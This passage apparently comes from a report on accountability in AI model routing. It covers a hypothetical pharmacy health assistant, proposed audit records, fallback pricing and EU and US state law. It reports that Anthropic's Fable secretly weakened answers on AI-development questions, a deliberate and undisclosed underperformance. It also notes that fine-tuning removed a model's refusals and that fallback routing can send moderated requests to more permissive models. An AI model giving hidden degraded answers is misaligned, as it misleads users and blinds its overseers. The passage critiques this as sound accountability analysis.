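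The argument is reasonable, since secrecy would have affected few people and a visible safeguard may inconvenience many more. But those few would have been treated much worse. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags an engineer who asks why a training run keeps failing. After a refusal, the engineer would look for help elsewhere, but a deliberately weakened answer could waste a week of work and lead the engineer to conclude that a good method doesn't work.

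The engineer also couldn't report the false alarm, so Anthropic would have lost one of its best ways to learn how often the classifier was wrong. Anthropic could have made other errors without users noticing. It reports that early prototypes of the hidden limits made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, although it launched a later version.

The secrecy was also least effective against the rival labs it was aimed at. Anthropic had published the policy in a 319-page document, so a rival lab could learn of it and compare Fable's answers with another model's. Ordinary users were much less likely to have read the document.

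The reversal addressed the complaint about secrecy, but not the one that Anthropic restricts others while using its best model for its own research. Willison welcomed the change and said dropping this category of refusals entirely would be better.

### Records that make an answer traceable

A record of which model answered wouldn't have exposed the hidden limits, because Fable did write the weakened answers. A useful record also has to include the rules, software versions and safety measures involved.

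The vLLM plan that includes the "resolution lock" has four kinds of record in all. The table shows what each might contain in the pharmacy case.

| Record | What it holds | In the pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|
| Bundle | The design of the system: its interface, routing rules, policies and limits | Version 12 checks for jailbreak wording, then sends medical queries to "the medical specialist" |
| Binding | Which actual deployment fills each role in the design | "The medical specialist" is the bought-in model, running on the router operator's servers |
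| Resolution lock | The exact revision of every model and piece of software | Revision 3.2 of the specialist |
| Run record | Each decision, call, check, cost and outcome for one request, with references to the other three | Subject: medicine. Jailbreak check: passed. One call, to the specialist. Answer delivered |

Suppose the router operator's last safety test covered revision 3.1 of the specialist. An investigator can now send the same request to both revisions, repeating it several times with each because a model's answers vary.

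If revision 3.1 of the specialist model refuses and revision 3.2 answers, the specialist's maker released a less safe update and the router operator installed it without testing. If both answer, the specialist was already unsafe when the operator tested it, and either the test missed this or the operator ignored the result. If both refuse, the cause is probably something else, such as the earlier conversation or the instructions the router added.

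The bundle could also reveal a removed safeguard. Under vLLM's plan, relaxing a safety check requires a new version of the whole system, not just a change to the binding. If version 11 had a medical safety classifier and version 12 doesn't, the investigator can ask who approved version 12, so the operator should also record the approver's name.

These records are still a proposal, and commercial services offer much less. In April 2026, Schmalbach surveyed the documentation of eight platforms and serving systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenRouter, for *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026). Most exposed some facts about how they had handled a request, such as the priority level or the fallback model, but none offered a complete record that a customer could keep with the answer.

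Schmalbach proposes a short "route receipt" for each answer. It would have ten required fields, including the time, whether a fallback or safety measure was involved, and whether the model's name refers to a fixed version. The receipt would record that something did not happen, such as "no fallback", so that investigators can rule it out.

Such receipts could reveal trade secrets or help people evade safeguards, so Schmalbach would show different people different amounts of detail. A user might see only that a safety restriction applied, a developer would also see the model's version, and an auditor would see nearly everything. Any hidden field would be marked as hidden, with a reason. This approach would have suited Fable's limits on AI development, because Anthropic could have told users that a restriction applied without revealing what triggered it.

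Keeping records also creates privacy risks. A log of every request to a health assistant would contain very private information, so the operator has to decide how long to keep the log and who may read it.

### What an outside router can't know about closed models

In the pharmacy case, the router operator runs the specialist on its own servers and can check which revision is installed. The operator can't check this for a closed model from another company, so vLLM doesn't guarantee identical outputs from such providers.

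Secure hardware doesn't solve this if it covers only the router. According to Sacra's *Verifiable AI Routers Cannot Prove Execution*, the company EigenCloud can prove that its router ran approved code and sent a request to a named service. The provider of a closed model could still change the version or quietly switch to a fallback without invalidating the proof. This check would not have detected Fable's hidden limits either.

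The operator can reduce the uncertainty by requesting a fixed version. Providers often also offer a name ending in something like "latest", which points to a newer model after each release. Schmalbach gives the fictional example of a legal software company that tested one version of a model in March. By late April the same name pointed to a newer version, which left an important exception out of a contract summary.

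It would be unfair to blame a router operator for a change that the provider concealed. But an operator that routed medical questions to a "latest" model name, when it could have chosen a fixed version, accepted a foreseeable risk.

### Contracts that depend on which model answered

Schmalbach reports that when OpenRouter's customers list fallback models, the price already depends on which model is finally used. OpenAI similarly charges its standard rate for a request when it can't provide the priority service the customer asked for.

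OpenRouter can switch to a fallback model when a provider is down, is overloaded, or refuses to reply because of content moderation. A customer who lists a permissive model as protection against outages may therefore be sending it requests that a more careful provider has blocked. Since the customer chose the list, the customer should answer for this, provided that OpenRouter's documentation makes the behavior clear.

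In its contract for a routed service, the pharmacy could require fixed model versions, notice before any change to the pool of models, safety results for each model, and access to the run records after a harmful answer. Without such terms, it may not be able to prove which supplier was at fault.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act separates AI models from the AI systems that companies build with them. A company that puts either one on the market under its own name is its "provider", and providers have most of the duties. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that when one company builds a system around another's general-purpose model, the model's maker keeps the duties for the model and the system's builder takes on those for the system.

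Providers of general-purpose models have had specific duties since August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must explain their models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build on them, although providers of free, open-source models may be exempt. Providers of the most powerful models, usually those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test for severe risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026.

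A company that fine-tunes a model rarely takes on these duties. The Commission treats the company as the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, its duties cover only the changes it made. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* adds that if the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

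The computing power used for fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much it has changed a model's safety. Llama-3.1-8B began explaining how to rob a bank after fine-tuning on 1,600 everyday examples. If those examples averaged 300 tokens, one pass through them took about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, compared with about 7 × 10²³ for the model's original training. The Commission's threshold for this model is roughly ten million times higher than the total for that one pass.

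In the pharmacy case, the specialist's maker would therefore almost certainly have no duties as a model provider. The general model's maker might still have to provide documentation, but that would describe the model before fine-tuning, when it still refused. But the Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the law differently.

Many of the Act's strictest duties for systems apply only to uses it classes as high-risk, which many ordinary chatbots are not. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties, and they aren't in force yet. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A health assistant that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the later date.

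Once these duties apply, Article 25 will determine who has them. In the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

If the health assistant is high-risk, the pharmacy would become its provider by selling it under its own name. The company that first put the system on the market would stop being its provider, but would have to give the pharmacy documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". The company can avoid these obligations by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

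The word "known" is a weakness, because a company that never tested for a failure has nothing to disclose. The pharmacy should therefore ask for specific tests in its contracts. It could do so in the written agreement that Article 25 requires between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models and components, which covers the information and help they will provide. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they supply general-purpose models. A project that gives away routing software would therefore not need such an agreement, but the maker of an open general-purpose model in the pool would.

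The EU AI Act has no separate category for router operators. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sorts the companies involved into makers of foundation models, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. A router operator would usually be an integrator if it sells the finished system, or a supplier if it sells the pharmacy a component.

It's also unclear whether replacing one model in a pool counts as a substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this and on responsibilities along the value chain. Operators might put off even safety improvements if every replacement counted, but if none did, they could gradually replace every model in an approved system.

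Splitting a task among several models probably won't avoid the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* reports that the Commission's draft extends its approach to connected systems and agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose.

### California, New York and Illinois

The main American state laws on advanced AI cover the companies that develop the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing severe risks. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and also focus on large frontier developers. New York will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with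 15 days in California. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

These duties fall on a model's developer, not on the operator of a service that uses it. They cover OpenAI and Anthropic as developers, whether or not the companies route requests among their models. In California, a developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A new routing rule that leaves every model unchanged probably wouldn't require a report, even if it sent a much larger number of dangerous requests to the weakest model.

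An independent router operator that hasn't trained a frontier model isn't a frontier developer under SB 53, no matter how many people use its service. The New York and Illinois laws probably don't cover it either, since they also regulate developers.

The pharmacy's harmful answer would probably fall outside SB 53 even if a frontier developer had made every model in the pool. The law mainly concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A person poisoned with the assistant's help would have to rely on other laws, such as those on negligence and defective products.
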